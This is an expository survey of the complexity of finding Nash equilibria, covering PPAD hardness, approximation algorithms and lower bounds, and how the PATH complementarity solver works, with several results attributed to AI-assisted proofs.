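*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) proves, without the extra assumptions, that PPAD is hard on average in the random oracle model. In this idealised setting, everyone can query the same completely random function, which cryptographers use as a stand-in for a good hash function.

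Their hard problem concerns a large family of sets of points. The random function gives every point a label from 1 to r or leaves it blank, and a set is a solution if no label occurs in it exactly once. To prove that a solution exists, assign each set the product, over all labels i, of 1 minus the number of its points with label i. This product is non-zero exactly when the set is a solution. Each set also has a sign, +1 or −1, chosen so that the signed products add up to zero whatever the labels are. One special set has only blank points, so its product is 1, and the signed products of the other sets must add up to −1. At least one of those sets is therefore a solution, and this kind of cancellation places the problem in PPAD. The sets overlap so little that a solver that reads polynomially many labels sees a substantial part of only a few of them, and has a negligible chance of finding a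 solution.

Earlier cryptographic proofs all used a smaller class, UEOPL, whose problems have a single line with a quantity that rises along it. Fleming and colleagues also showed that in their setting, polynomially many queries are enough to solve any UEOPL problem if computation between queries is free, so the earlier approach could not have given their result. They leave open whether a standard cryptographic assumption can replace the random function. It is also unknown whether the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, implies that PPAD is hard.

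Another result from 2026 is a reason for caution about unproved assumptions. The exponential time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, held that satisfiability requires time exponential in the number of variables. Researchers relied on it for almost thirty years. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that an OpenAI model refuted it in October with a proof checked in Lean. The proof that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete does not use the hypothesis, and neither do the black-box bounds or the theorem of Fleming and colleagues.

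## How hard it is to find an approximate equilibrium

Whether accepting a small regret ε makes an equilibrium easier to find depends on how ε compares with n, the number of strategies per player. Complexity theorists distinguish three sizes of ε, here for two players and payoffs between 0 and 1:

| Regret ε in an n×n game | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Exponentially small, such as 2⁻ⁿ | PPAD-complete |
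| Inverse-polynomial, such as 1/n or 1/n³ | PPAD-complete |
| Constant | Time n^O(log n) for every ε, and polynomial time if ε is above about 0.3095 |

### From exact equilibria to six digits

If ε is small enough, an approximate equilibrium leads directly to an exact one. Given a profile in which every strategy in use is within ε of a best response, we keep its supports, let the strategies in them fall short of the best payoff by up to t, and minimise t by linear programming. The smallest t is at most ε, and it is a fraction whose denominator has at most polynomially many digits. If ε is below the smallest positive fraction of this kind, the minimum must be zero, and the linear program returns an exact equilibrium. An algorithm whose running time grew polynomially with the number of correct digits would therefore find exact equilibria in polynomial time.

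Chen, Deng and Teng's hardness theorem covers much larger errors, ε = n⁻ᶜ for any constant c > 0. Proving hardness for one value of c is enough, because adding many plainly bad strategies to a hard game raises n without making the game easier. So no algorithm runs in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε unless PPAD = P.

A solver run to six digits has ε = 10⁻⁶. This is formally a constant, since it does not change with n, so the theorem does not apply to it. In practice the inverse-polynomial case is the better guide, because in a 100×100 game 10⁻⁶ equals n⁻³, and the algorithm for constant errors is far too slow at that size. The theorem does not rule out a method that reaches six digits quickly on most games, or on all games up to some size. It also concerns regret, which can differ from the residual that a solver reports.

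### Small random changes to the payoffs

The simplex method for linear programming also takes exponentially many steps on specially built examples, yet it is fast in practice. Spielman and Teng explained this with smoothed analysis, showing that if small random noise is added to the data of any linear program, a version of the simplex method takes polynomially many steps on average. Small random noise might likewise have shortened the Lemke–Howson paths in games where they are exponentially long.

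Chen, Deng and Teng showed that a fast algorithm for games with random noise in their payoffs would also give a fast way to find approximate equilibria of every game. Adding a random number between −σ and σ to each payoff changes the expected payoff of any strategy pair by at most σ, and therefore any regret by at most 2σ. An exact equilibrium of the noisy game is therefore a 2σ-Nash equilibrium of the original. If an algorithm solved noisy games in expected time polynomial in n and 1/σ, then with σ = 1/(2n) it would find a 1/n-Nash equilibrium of any game in expected polynomial time, and every problem in PPAD would have a randomised polynomial-time algorithm.

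This argument needs noise that shrinks as the game grows, because for a constant σ it yields only a constant regret. In 2020 Boodaghians, Brakensiek, Hopkins and Rubinstein proved by another route that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-hard under randomised reductions with constant noise too. They built a random zero-sum game into the hard instances, which remain hard after the noise is added. An approximate equilibrium of a noisy game is easier to find.

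### Sampling from an equilibrium

In 2003 Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found an algorithm for constant ε based on a simple sampling argument. Suppose (x, y) is an equilibrium of an n×n game. Draw k rows at random with the probabilities in x, and k columns with the probabilities in y, allowing repeats. Let x̂ and ŷ be the mixed strategies that play each drawn strategy in proportion to how often it was drawn.

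The payoff of row i against ŷ is an average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with expected value (Ay)ᵢ. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average differs from (Ay)ᵢ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2). The two players have 2n strategies in total, so the probability that any strategy's payoff is off by more than ε/2 is at most 4n·e^(−kε²/2). If k exceeds 2 ln(4n)/ε², this bound is less than 1, so at least one possible draw keeps every strategy's payoff within ε/2 of its expected value.

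In that draw, every row that x̂ uses is also in the support of x, so it earns the equilibrium payoff u against y and at least u − ε/2 against ŷ. No row earns more than u against y, so none earns more than u + ε/2 against ŷ. Every row that x̂ uses is therefore within ε of a best response to ŷ. The same holds for the columns, so (x̂, ŷ) is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The algorithm does not need (x, y) as input. Every game has an equilibrium, so every game has an ε-Nash equilibrium in which all probabilities are multiples of 1/k, with k = O(log n / ε²). The algorithm tries all pairs of such strategies and computes their regrets. Each player has at most nᵏ such strategies, so the running time is n^O(log n / ε²), or n^O(log n) for a fixed ε. This is quasi-polynomial growth, which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential.

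For games of ordinary size, the method is worse than support enumeration. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound gives k = 1,199 and about 10³⁰¹ pairs to try. Support enumeration has only about 10⁶⁰ pairs of supports to try in the same game, and it finds an exact equilibrium. At this ε, k falls below n only when each player has more than about 1,800 strategies. For six-digit accuracy (ε = 10⁻⁶) and n = 100, the bound gives k of about 1.2 × 10¹³.

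Because of this algorithm, if finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game were PPAD-complete for some constant ε, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Few researchers expect that, so evidence that the problem is hard for constant ε must come from something other than a PPAD-completeness proof.

### Guarantees in polynomial time

For larger ε, polynomial-time algorithms exist. The simplest good one, by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, guarantees a regret of at most 1/2 in three steps:

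1. Pick any row i, and let column j be a best response to it.
2. Let row k be a best response to column j.
3. The row player plays i and k with probability 1/2 each, and the column player plays j.

The row player has no regret when playing k and regret of at most 1 when playing i, so the average is at most 1/2. Column j is a best response to i and has regret of at most 1 against k, so the column player's regret is also at most 1/2. Matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, reaches this bound. If i is heads, the column player answers with tails, so k is tails. The row player then wins half the time but could win every time by always playing tails.

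Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, trace the guarantees that followed, up to their own in October 2026:

| Algorithm | Guaranteed regret |
|---|---|
| Kontogiannis, Panagopoulou and Spirakis | 0.75 |
| Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, first | 0.5 |
| Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, second | 0.382 |
| Bosse, Byrka and Markakis | 0.364 |
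| Tsaknakis and Spirakis | 0.3393 |
| Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis | 0.3333 |
| Li and Li | 0.3095 |

The last three and the figure of 0.382 hold up to an extra error δ, which the user can make as small as desired, though a smaller δ means a longer running time.

### Descent on the larger regret

Tsaknakis and Spirakis minimise f, the larger of the two players' regrets, which is zero exactly at the equilibria. Their method first equalises the two regrets without raising f. It then solves a linear program to find the direction in which f falls fastest, takes a small step in that direction and repeats. Because f is not convex in both strategies together, the descent can get stuck at a profile that is far from an equilibrium, but Tsaknakis and Spirakis bounded the regret of the outcome.

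Suppose the descent has stopped at (x, y), where both regrets equal f. The dual of the linear program then supplies a weight ρ between 0 and 1 and two more strategies: x̄, a best response to y, and ȳ, a best response to x. For every pair (x′, y′) they satisfy

f ≤ ρ(x̄ᵀAy′ − xᵀAy′ − x′ᵀAy + xᵀAy) + (1 − ρ)(x′ᵀBȳ − x′ᵀBy − xᵀBy′ + xᵀBy).

The first bracket is the row player's regret plus the rate at which it changes as the profile moves towards (x′, y′), measured with x̄ as the best response. The second bracket is the same for the column player. The inequality holds because no direction lowers the larger regret.

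Define two numbers:

- λ = x̄ᵀAȳ − xᵀAȳ, the row player's gain from using x̄ instead of x against ȳ;
- μ = x̄ᵀBȳ − x̄ᵀBy, the column player's gain from using ȳ instead of y against x̄.

Setting x′ = x and y′ = ȳ in the inequality gives f ≤ ρλ, and setting x′ = x̄ and y′ = y gives f ≤ (1 − ρ)μ. For any ρ, the smaller of these bounds is at most λμ/(λ + μ). Since λ and μ are at most 1, this is at most 1/2, so the descent never stops at a regret above 1/2.

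This bound is weakest when λ and μ are both close to 1, but then both players get nearly the highest possible payoff from (x̄, ȳ) and so have little regret. For cases in between, suppose λ ≥ μ. Let the column player use ȳ, and let the row player use x̄ with probability p and x otherwise. The column player's regret is at most p(1 − μ), because ȳ is a best response to x and earns at least μ against x̄. The row player earns at least pλ, so their regret is at most 1 − pλ. With p = 1/(1 + λ − μ), both bounds equal (1 − μ)/(1 + λ − μ).

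The algorithm returns whichever profile has less regret. The worst case is λ ≈ 0.81 and μ ≈ 0.58, where both bounds equal 0.3393.

Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis kept the descent and added another candidate built from a best response to an equal mixture of the opponent's two strategies, such as y and ȳ. This lowered the guarantee to 1/3 after fifteen years without progress. Each of these two algorithms does no better than its guarantee on some games, so a sharper analysis could not improve either guarantee.

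### Below one third

Li and Li also start from the stuck profile, but they add two operations that take both players' regrets into account. The first fixes one player's strategy and uses linear programming to find the opponent's strategy that minimizes the larger of the two regrets. The dual of this program gives another strategy for the player whose strategy was fixed. The second operation mixes x with x̄ and y with ȳ, and looks for the best pair of weights. The algorithm applies the first operation to x̄ and ȳ, applies it again to the two dual strategies, and then mixes once. Of the five profiles this produces, it returns the one with the least regret.

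Their proof starts by assuming that all five profiles have regret above some number r. The optimality conditions of the operations then give a fixed list of inequalities between a few payoffs, whatever the size of the game. No numbers satisfy all of these inequalities when r is above about 0.30954, so at least one profile has regret no higher than that. OpenAI's Codex proposed and refined the algorithm and developed the proof. Li and Li began the work after correspondence about a preprint by Davit Gondauri, which had passed the barrier by only 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

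In the same month, Jaillet and Farina (2026), in *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, reached 1 − 1/√2, about 0.2929, for symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and swap payoffs when they swap roles (B = Aᵀ). They solve zero-sum games instead of using descent. In the first, the row player chooses a pair (i, j), the column player chooses k, and the row player receives Aᵢₖ − Aₖⱼ. Let v be the value of this game, the largest expected payoff the row player can guarantee.

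If both players of the original game adopt the column player's optimal strategy from the zero-sum game, their regret is at most v. If both adopt the row player's optimal distribution over i, each earns at least 2v, so their regret is at most 1 − 2v. The smaller of these two bounds is at most 1/3. To get below 1/3, Jaillet and Farina repair the second profile by mixing in further strategies from zero-sum games restricted to the near-best responses. One repair lowers the bound to 0.3229, and thirteen lower it to 0.3.

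Regrets of this size are too large for a final answer, since a player could still gain nearly a third of the payoff range by switching strategies. In the restaurant game, tossing coins already gives a regret of 1/8.

### Rubinstein's lower bound

The descent methods leave open whether an ε-Nash equilibrium can be found in polynomial time for every constant ε. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved conditionally that it cannot. For some constant ε > 0, which he did not calculate, the problem takes time n^(log^(1−o(1)) n), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. Under the same condition, the sampling algorithm is therefore nearly optimal for small constant ε.

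The condition is the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD, the assumption that solving End-of-the-Line takes time 2^Ω̃(m), where m is the length of the description of the two circuits. The tilde hides polylogarithmic factors, so the hypothesis allows an algorithm that runs in time 2^(m/(log m)³), for example, but not one that runs in time 2^(m^0.99).

Rubinstein turns an End-of-the-Line instance of size m into a two-player game with N = 2^(m^(1/2+o(1))) strategies per player. Then m is about (log N)², so a running time of 2ᵐ is about N^(log N). In the game, Alice's mixed strategy describes a point a in a high-dimensional cube, and Bob's describes a point b. Alice's payoff is higher the closer a is to b, and Bob's is higher the closer b is to F(a), where F is a function whose fixed points encode the ends of lines. In equilibrium, a, b and F(a) are nearly equal.

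With constant regret, they coincide only on average, and a small share of the coordinates may be completely wrong. In the older construction, neighbouring vertices on a line corresponded to neighbouring points of the cube, so a few wrong coordinates could make it unclear where the line goes. Rubinstein instead encodes each vertex with an error-correcting code, so that any two vertices differ in a constant share of their coordinates.

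A second difficulty is that a single pure strategy can describe only about √m coordinates, but F(a) depends on all of them. Rubinstein therefore attaches to each vertex a proof that it is valid, written so that a checker needs to read only about √m positions.

### What the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis changes

Under the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with at most three variables per clause, takes time at least 2^(cv) for some c > 0, where v is the number of variables. The October 2026 algorithm that refuted the hypothesis takes time 2^O(v log log v / √log v), up to a polynomial factor. The saving is small for a million variables, where log log v / √log v is about 0.97 with base-2 logarithms, before counting the constant hidden by the O. But this factor tends to zero as v grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cv for every c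 > 0.

The PPAD version of the hypothesis allows polylogarithmic factors, so a saving of √log m / log log m does not contradict it. One can check this by applying the new algorithm directly to End-of-the-Line. A formula with about one variable per gate can express that x is a solution. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, a 2026 paper that states the hypothesis in full, includes the indices that specify the wiring in the length m. Each index takes about log m bits, so the circuits have at most about m/log m gates and inputs.

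Trying every input therefore takes time 2^O(m/log m), which is already less than 2ᵐ. The new algorithm would take time 2^O(m log log m / (log m)^(3/2)). That can be faster than trying every input, but the exponent is still m divided by a polylogarithmic factor, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, who had stated the PPAD hypothesis a year earlier, observed that a reduction of this type needs only 2^(m^α) hardness, for some α above 1/2, to rule out polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for every constant ε would, through Rubinstein's game, solve End-of-the-Line in time 2^(m^(1/2+o(1))). The 3-SAT algorithm is far slower than that.

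Published comments on other problems suggest the same. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that even an encoding with n log n variables loses the whole gain.

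The refutation still weakens the case for the PPAD hypothesis. Rubinstein defended that hypothesis partly by citing lower bounds for black-box circuits, which still stand, and partly by pointing to its similarity to the ordinary hypothesis, which has now been refuted. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that theorists disagree about whether weaker forms of the ordinary hypothesis are reasonable.

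### A PCP theorem for PPAD

Before Rubinstein's proof, *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015) proposed another route to the same lower bound. It starts from a many-player game in which each player has two strategies and interacts with only three others. Two new players each control one side of this game, with m old players per side. A pure strategy for a new player names a block of about √m old players and a choice for each of them, so there are about 2^√m pure strategies. Two blocks typically share about one interaction, which is enough to check the new players' choices against each other. The method is called birthday repetition, after the puzzle about how many people must be in a room before two are likely to share a birthday.

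A new player with constant regret can play badly on a small share of the blocks. An approximate equilibrium of the two-player game therefore guarantees only that most of the old players are close to a best response. So the proof needs to start from a problem that stays hard even if solutions may violate some of its conditions.

The PCP theorem (short for probabilistically checkable proofs) provides such problems for NP. In 2015 Babichenko and colleagues conjectured a counterpart for PPAD about generalized circuits, which are networks of approximate gates that can contain cycles. The conjecture is that, for some constants ε and δ, finding values that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates to within ε is as hard as End-of-the-Line.

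Their original version also requires the reduction to be quasilinear, meaning that an instance of size m becomes a circuit of size m times a polylogarithmic factor. The size matters because of the square root in birthday repetition. If the reduction squared the size, the game would have about 2ᵐ strategies. A lower bound of 2ᵐ on the running time would then be only about the number of strategies, which does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm.

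In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the quasilinear version, produced by one of its unreleased models and released as *A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD* (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Combined with the theorem of Babichenko and colleagues, it gives a lower bound of n^Ω̃(log n) for two-player games with a small constant ε, slightly sharper than Rubinstein's. This bound still depends on ETH for PPAD, because the PCP theorem carries hardness over to approximate problems but does not prove that End-of-the-Line is hard.

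The theorem matters more outside two-player games, where it removes an assumption from several results. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which N buyers use artificial money to buy probability shares of N goods. It proves that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the error per buyer is a constant divided by N. With a constant error per buyer, the total misdirected spending can be enough to break a fixed share of the gadgets, so hardness in that case rested on the PCP conjecture. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) similarly proves hardness unconditionally for inverse-polynomial error but only conditionally for constant error.

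Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) study markets in which buyers with fixed budgets accept a bundle slightly worse than the best they can afford (*Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*). They proved that finding an equilibrium of such a market with a constant shortfall is PPAD-hard if the conjecture holds, and that hardness for a broad class of these markets would imply the conjecture.

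### Constant error with many players

Allowing a constant error helps much less when a game has many players. A full payoff table for 30 players with two strategies each has about 32 billion entries, so such games need a shorter description. In a polymatrix game, every pair of players plays a two-player game, and each player's payoff is the total from their games. For 30 players this takes 435 pairs of 2×2 matrices, or 3,480 numbers. The sampling argument still shows that simple approximate equilibria exist, but the number of candidates is exponential in the number of players. Rounding each player's probability of playing their first strategy to a multiple of 0.05 leaves 21³⁰ profiles, about 5 × 10³⁹.

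Rubinstein had shown, without assuming ETH, that finding approximate equilibria of such many-player games is PPAD-complete for some constant ε. His proof used generalized circuits, and he did not calculate the constant. Later work has made it explicit. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) introduces a simpler problem in which every value is 0, 1 or "undefined" and there are only a few types of gate. Its key gate, PURIFY, has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs copy it, and if the input is undefined, at least one output must be 0 or 1. PURIFY replaces the 68,921 grid points that Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou used to get around brittle comparisons. With this gate, the hardness result for generalized circuits was extended to every gate error below 1/10.

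*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) shows that finding values that satisfy every gate of a generalized circuit to within ε is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and takes polynomial time for ε ≥ 1/6. The hardness proof builds a PURIFY gate from twelve ordinary gates, which works only if their errors are below 1/6. Previously, a polynomial-time method was known only for ε ≥ 1/2, where setting every variable to 1/2 satisfies every gate.

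The algorithm for ε = 1/6 starts with every variable unresolved and passes information through the gates. Each variable is in one of seven states and can only move to a more definite one. Each state stands for one of the values 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 5/6. Once a comparison gate's inputs determine its output, that output never changes. Larger errors need a separate argument, because a solution for one ε can fail for a larger one. For example, a NOT gate with input 0.18 and output 0.5 is acceptable at ε = 1/6, because 0.18 is greater than 1/6 and so does not count as 0. At ε = 0.2 it does, so the output must be at least 0.8.

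Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos also bound the share δ of gates that may fail in the PCP theorem. For every constant ε, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a solution if more than a fifth of the gates may fail, so δ is at most 1/5 unless PPAD = P.

The limit of 1/6 applies to circuits, and reductions that start directly from PURIFY gates can prove stronger hardness results for games. In 2023 Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos showed that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium in graphical games with two strategies per player is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/2. This settles the case, because players who each choose between their two strategies with equal probability are always in a 1/2-Nash equilibrium.

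When the number of players is fixed, the full payoff table has a manageable size, and the sampling algorithm still takes quasi-polynomial time. For three players, Li and Li cite a polynomial-time approximation guarantee of 0.5. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) extends Rubinstein's bound to every constant ε below 1, again under ETH for PPAD, using a larger but fixed number of players.

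## How the PATH solver works

PATH combines Newton's method for equations with Lemke-style pivoting, which determines which strategies are in use. It has several fallbacks for when this combination makes no progress. Unless PPAD = P, no solver, including PATH, can quickly find an equilibrium of every large general-sum game.

### Why bounds break Newton's method

Newton's method solves a system of equations F(z) = 0. It replaces F with its linear approximation at the current point, solves the resulting linear equations, and repeats from their solution, which is called the Newton point. For z² − 2 = 0, whose positive solution is about 1.41421, the method starting from 2 gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422. Close to a solution, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step.

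An MCP has no single system of equations to solve. Each variable with a lower bound must satisfy either its equation or its bound, so n such variables give 2ⁿ possible systems. Consider the one-variable problem

0 ≤ z ⊥ z² + 1 ≥ 0.

Since z² + 1 is always positive, the solution is at the lower bound, z = 0. Newton's method for z² + 1 = 0 ignores this bound. Starting from 2, it moves to 0.75, then −0.29, then 1.57, and it never converges because the equation has no real solution.

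### The normal map

PATH turns the whole MCP into one system of equations with a function that Dirkse credits to Eaves and Robinson. Let s be a point whose coordinates can take any value, and let π(s) be the nearest point that respects the bounds. To compute π(s), raise every coordinate that is below its lower bound to that bound, lower every coordinate that is above its upper bound to that bound, and leave the others alone. The normal map is

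N(s) = F(π(s)) + s − π(s).

If N(s) = 0, then z = π(s) solves the MCP. To see why, rewrite the equation as F(z) = z − s and look at one coordinate at a time:

- If sᵢ is within its bounds, then zᵢ = sᵢ and Fᵢ(z) = 0.
- If sᵢ is below the lower bound ℓᵢ, then zᵢ = ℓᵢ and Fᵢ(z) = ℓᵢ − sᵢ > 0.
- If sᵢ is above the upper bound hᵢ, then zᵢ = hᵢ and Fᵢ(z) = hᵢ − sᵢ < 0.

These are the three cases in the definition of an MCP. Conversely, if z solves the MCP, then s = z − F(z) is a zero of the normal map.

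In the one-variable example, N(s) is s² + 1 when s ≥ 0 and 1 + s when s < 0. Its only zero is s = −1, so the solution is π(−1) = 0. In a game, one coordinate of s represents both the probability and the slack in a strategy's complementarity condition. A positive coordinate equals the probability, and at a solution a negative coordinate equals minus the slack.

The normal map has kinks where a coordinate crosses a bound. In the example, the slope changes from 1 to 0 at s = 0. The ordinary Newton method needs a slope at every point, so it has to be modified to handle these kinks.

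### One major iteration

In PATH's log, each Newton step is a major iteration and each pivot is a minor iteration. A major iteration begins by linearising F at z = π(s), which gives a matrix M and a vector q. PATH does not linearise the projection π, so the approximation is piecewise linear. Finding a zero of this approximation is equivalent to solving a linear MCP with the original bounds.

To solve the linear MCP, PATH follows a path from the current point. Let r = N(s) be the current error, and let w hold the amounts by which the coordinates of s are below their lower bounds. As t goes from 0 to 1, the points on the path satisfy

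Mz + q − w = (1 − t)r,

with a similar term if there are upper bounds. At t = 0 the equation holds at the current point. At t = 1 the right-hand side is zero, so the path has reached the Newton point. In between, either zᵢ is at its lower bound or wᵢ is zero, and the pivots follow Lemke's rule, with t in place of the auxiliary variable.

On the one-variable problem the method takes three major iterations:

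| Major iteration | Starting s | Size of N(s) | Linearised F | Newton point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4z − 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5625 | 1.5z + 0.4375 | −0.4375 |
| 3 | −0.4375 | 0.5625 | 1 | −1 |

In the second iteration, z falls to its bound of 0 at t = 0.72. From there, z stays at 0 and w increases instead, so the path bends. This pivot determines which system to solve.

PATH's version of Lemke's method starts at the current point, rather than far away on an unbounded edge as the original does. The error in the linearised problem shrinks exactly in proportion to 1 − t along the path. Close to the current point, the linearised and true problems hardly differ, so the true error also falls over the first part of the path, which makes even an unfinished path useful.

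The Newton point itself may be worse than the current point, since it can be far from where the linearisation is accurate. PATH must then choose a nearer point. Dirkse compared three ways of searching the path:

- A forward search checks the true error after every pivot. It stops at the first bad point, even if the end of the path would have been good.
- A backward search tests the Newton point first, but it has to store every corner of the path.
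- Dirkse's own search, called backtracing, also tests the Newton point first. It stores only the name of the variable that entered at each pivot, and reverses the pivots if it has to go back.

Later versions simplified this search. Ferris, Kanzow and Munson (1998), in *Feasible Descent Algorithms for Mixed Complementarity Problems*, projected the straight line from the current point to the Newton point onto the bounds and searched along the projected line. The current manual lists both this option and the plain straight line, which is the default. PATH still follows the bent path to find the Newton point, but no longer searches back along that path.

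When PATH starts from the current point, the pivots can cycle. Ferris and Munson describe a rule of thumb for handling this. If a variable enters too many times, PATH stops and returns the point with the largest t so far. If five linear problems in a row fail, PATH tries a start like Lemke's, which usually takes many more pivots. In a game, this start sets all the probabilities aside and keeps only u, v and the slacks. The equations that make the probabilities add up to 1 contain none of these variables, so the starting matrix has two rows of zeros, which PATH must repair before it can pivot.

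### The restaurant game in one iteration

For a two-player game, F is linear, so its linearisation is exact, and the first Newton point is an equilibrium if the path reaches t = 1. In the restaurant game, the starting point determines which equilibrium is found. The calculations below follow the basic path, without PATH's preliminary steps, and set w to the slack of each strategy that starts with probability zero.

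Suppose both players start by playing each action with probability 1/2. All four probabilities are positive, so the path leads to the point where all four slacks are zero, which is the mixed equilibrium. The path is a straight line and doesn't touch a bound. The same happens from any start in which all four probabilities are positive, whatever the values of u and v.

GAMS sets variables to 0 if the modeller gives no starting values. Every strategy's slack is then also 0. PATH treats a variable as held at its bound only if its slack is positive, so the four probabilities rise together and PATH again finds the mixed equilibrium.

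Suppose Alice starts with Italian and Bob with Thai, and the starting payoffs are u = 2 and v = 3. Alice's slack for Thai is 1, and Bob's slack for Italian is 2.

1. As t increases, u and v fall. At t = 1/2, u has fallen to 1, which is what Thai would earn Alice, so her slack for Thai is zero.
2. Alice's probability of Thai rises from 0 to 1, while t stays at 1/2.
3. Her slack for Italian then increases, and t rises to 1. Both players choose Thai, with u = 1 and v = 2.

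If the starting payoffs are u = 3 and v = 2 instead, Bob's slack reaches zero first, so he switches and both players choose Italian. The starting strategies are the same in both cases, so changing only the initial guess for the payoffs can change the solution.

| Starting strategies | Starting u, v | Equilibrium found |
|---|---|---|
| Both toss a coin | Any | Mixed |
| Both Italian | 1, 1 | Both Italian |
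| Alice Italian, Bob Thai | 2, 3 | Both Thai |
| Alice Italian, Bob Thai | 3, 2 | Both Italian |

Some starting points have no path of this kind. Suppose Alice starts by choosing Italian with certainty and Bob starts by choosing each option with probability 1/2. Then both of Bob's slacks must be zero and Alice's probabilities must add up to 1, which gives three equations in two unknowns, x₁ and v. The matrix is therefore singular, as it is whenever the two starting supports have different sizes and every unused strategy has a positive slack.

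PATH can handle a singular matrix by adding artificial variables or by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to M (a proximal perturbation). The perturbed problem differs slightly from the original, so PATH reduces the perturbation at each major iteration and solves again. A linear problem can therefore take more than one major iteration. In the manual's example, a linear transport model with 11 variables took 15 major iterations and 31 pivots while the perturbation shrank from 9 to about 0.000005.

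The perturbation also makes the sign of an equation matter. Writing the sum condition as 1 − **1**ᵀx makes the perturbed matrix of a zero-sum game positive definite, so the linear problem is easy. Writing it as **1**ᵀx − 1 gives the same solutions, but the matrix is indefinite for small perturbations. Ferris and Munson warn that PATH is less likely to solve models with the wrong sign.

### Three players need repeated linearisation

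With three players, F contains products of probabilities, so one linear solve is no longer enough. For example, when the three neighbours can each volunteer to clear a path, each stays home with probability 1/√2 in the symmetric equilibrium.

If all three start at a common probability p, the linearised condition gives a new probability of (p² + 1/2)/(2p). From p = 0.5, the major iterations give:

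| Major iteration | Probability of staying home | Distance from 1/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.70833 | 0.0012 |
| 3 | 0.7071078 | 0.000001 |

PATH solves each linear problem here without any variable reaching a bound. In larger games, the support may change in several iterations, and each change takes at least one pivot.

### Measuring progress

PATH needs a merit function to decide whether a step is an improvement. The original version, published by Dirkse and Ferris in 1995, used the length of the vector N(s). This length is zero exactly at a solution, but it has kinks, so it may have no direction of steepest descent. That matters when the linear problem cannot be solved, which Ferris and colleagues say happens frequently when the user supplies a poor starting point.

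Their 1998 version uses the Fischer–Burmeister function instead:

φ(a, b) = √(a² + b²) − a − b.

The function φ(a, b) is zero exactly when a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and ab = 0. If φ(a, b) = 0, then a + b = √(a² + b²), so a + b is not negative, and squaring both sides gives 2ab = 0. One of the numbers is therefore zero and the other is not negative. For a variable with lower bound 0, PATH sets a = zᵢ and b = Fᵢ(z). For a free variable, it uses −Fᵢ(z) instead of φ. The merit function Ψ is half the sum of the squares of these values.

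The function φ has a kink at a = b = 0, but squaring it removes the kink, so Ψ is differentiable wherever F is continuously differentiable. If both players toss a coin in the restaurant game with u = v = 1, each has one strategy with probability 0.5 and slack 0.5. For each of these two strategies, φ(0.5, 0.5) = −0.293, and φ is zero for all other components, so Ψ is about 0.086.

When the linear solver fails repeatedly or the search finds no acceptable point, PATH can take a projected gradient step. It returns to the best point so far, moves in the direction that decreases Ψ fastest, and projects the result back onto the bounds. By default it takes at most five such steps before restarting. Ferris and colleagues counted only 274 of these steps in 732 test runs.

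### Accepting steps that look worse

A solver that requires improvement at every step can get stuck or make very slow progress. PATH therefore accepts a step only if the new value of Ψ is below a reference value by a margin that depends on the length of the step. The reference value is the largest of ten stored values, which all start at a multiple of the starting value of Ψ. After each accepted step, the new value of Ψ replaces the largest stored value.

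The current manual's table of options gives the multiple as 20, but its text gives 1. With 20, a run starting from the coin tosses above could accept a first step that raises Ψ from 0.086 to almost 1.7.

PATH also accepts short steps without checking Ψ, but it checks Ψ at least every ten iterations. If the check fails, PATH returns to the last point that passed, computes the Newton point again and searches for a better point on the way there. This is called a watchdog step.

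Dirkse shows how this works on a modified version of ETAMACRO, an economic model. The first two Newton steps made the error much larger, so PATH went back and took a shorter step. The same thing happened again. PATH then accepted a Newton step that any test requiring steady improvement would have rejected. That step reached the correct set of active bounds, and every later iteration needed a single pivot.

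### The crash phase, restarts and preprocessing

Before the first major iteration, PATH runs a crash phase, which tries to guess which bounds will be active at the solution. In a game, this amounts to guessing the supports. Each round solves one system of linear equations for the current guess, projects the result onto the bounds and updates the guess. A round can change the status of many bounds at once, whereas a pivot changes only one. By default, the phase stops after 50 rounds or as soon as a round leaves the guess unchanged.

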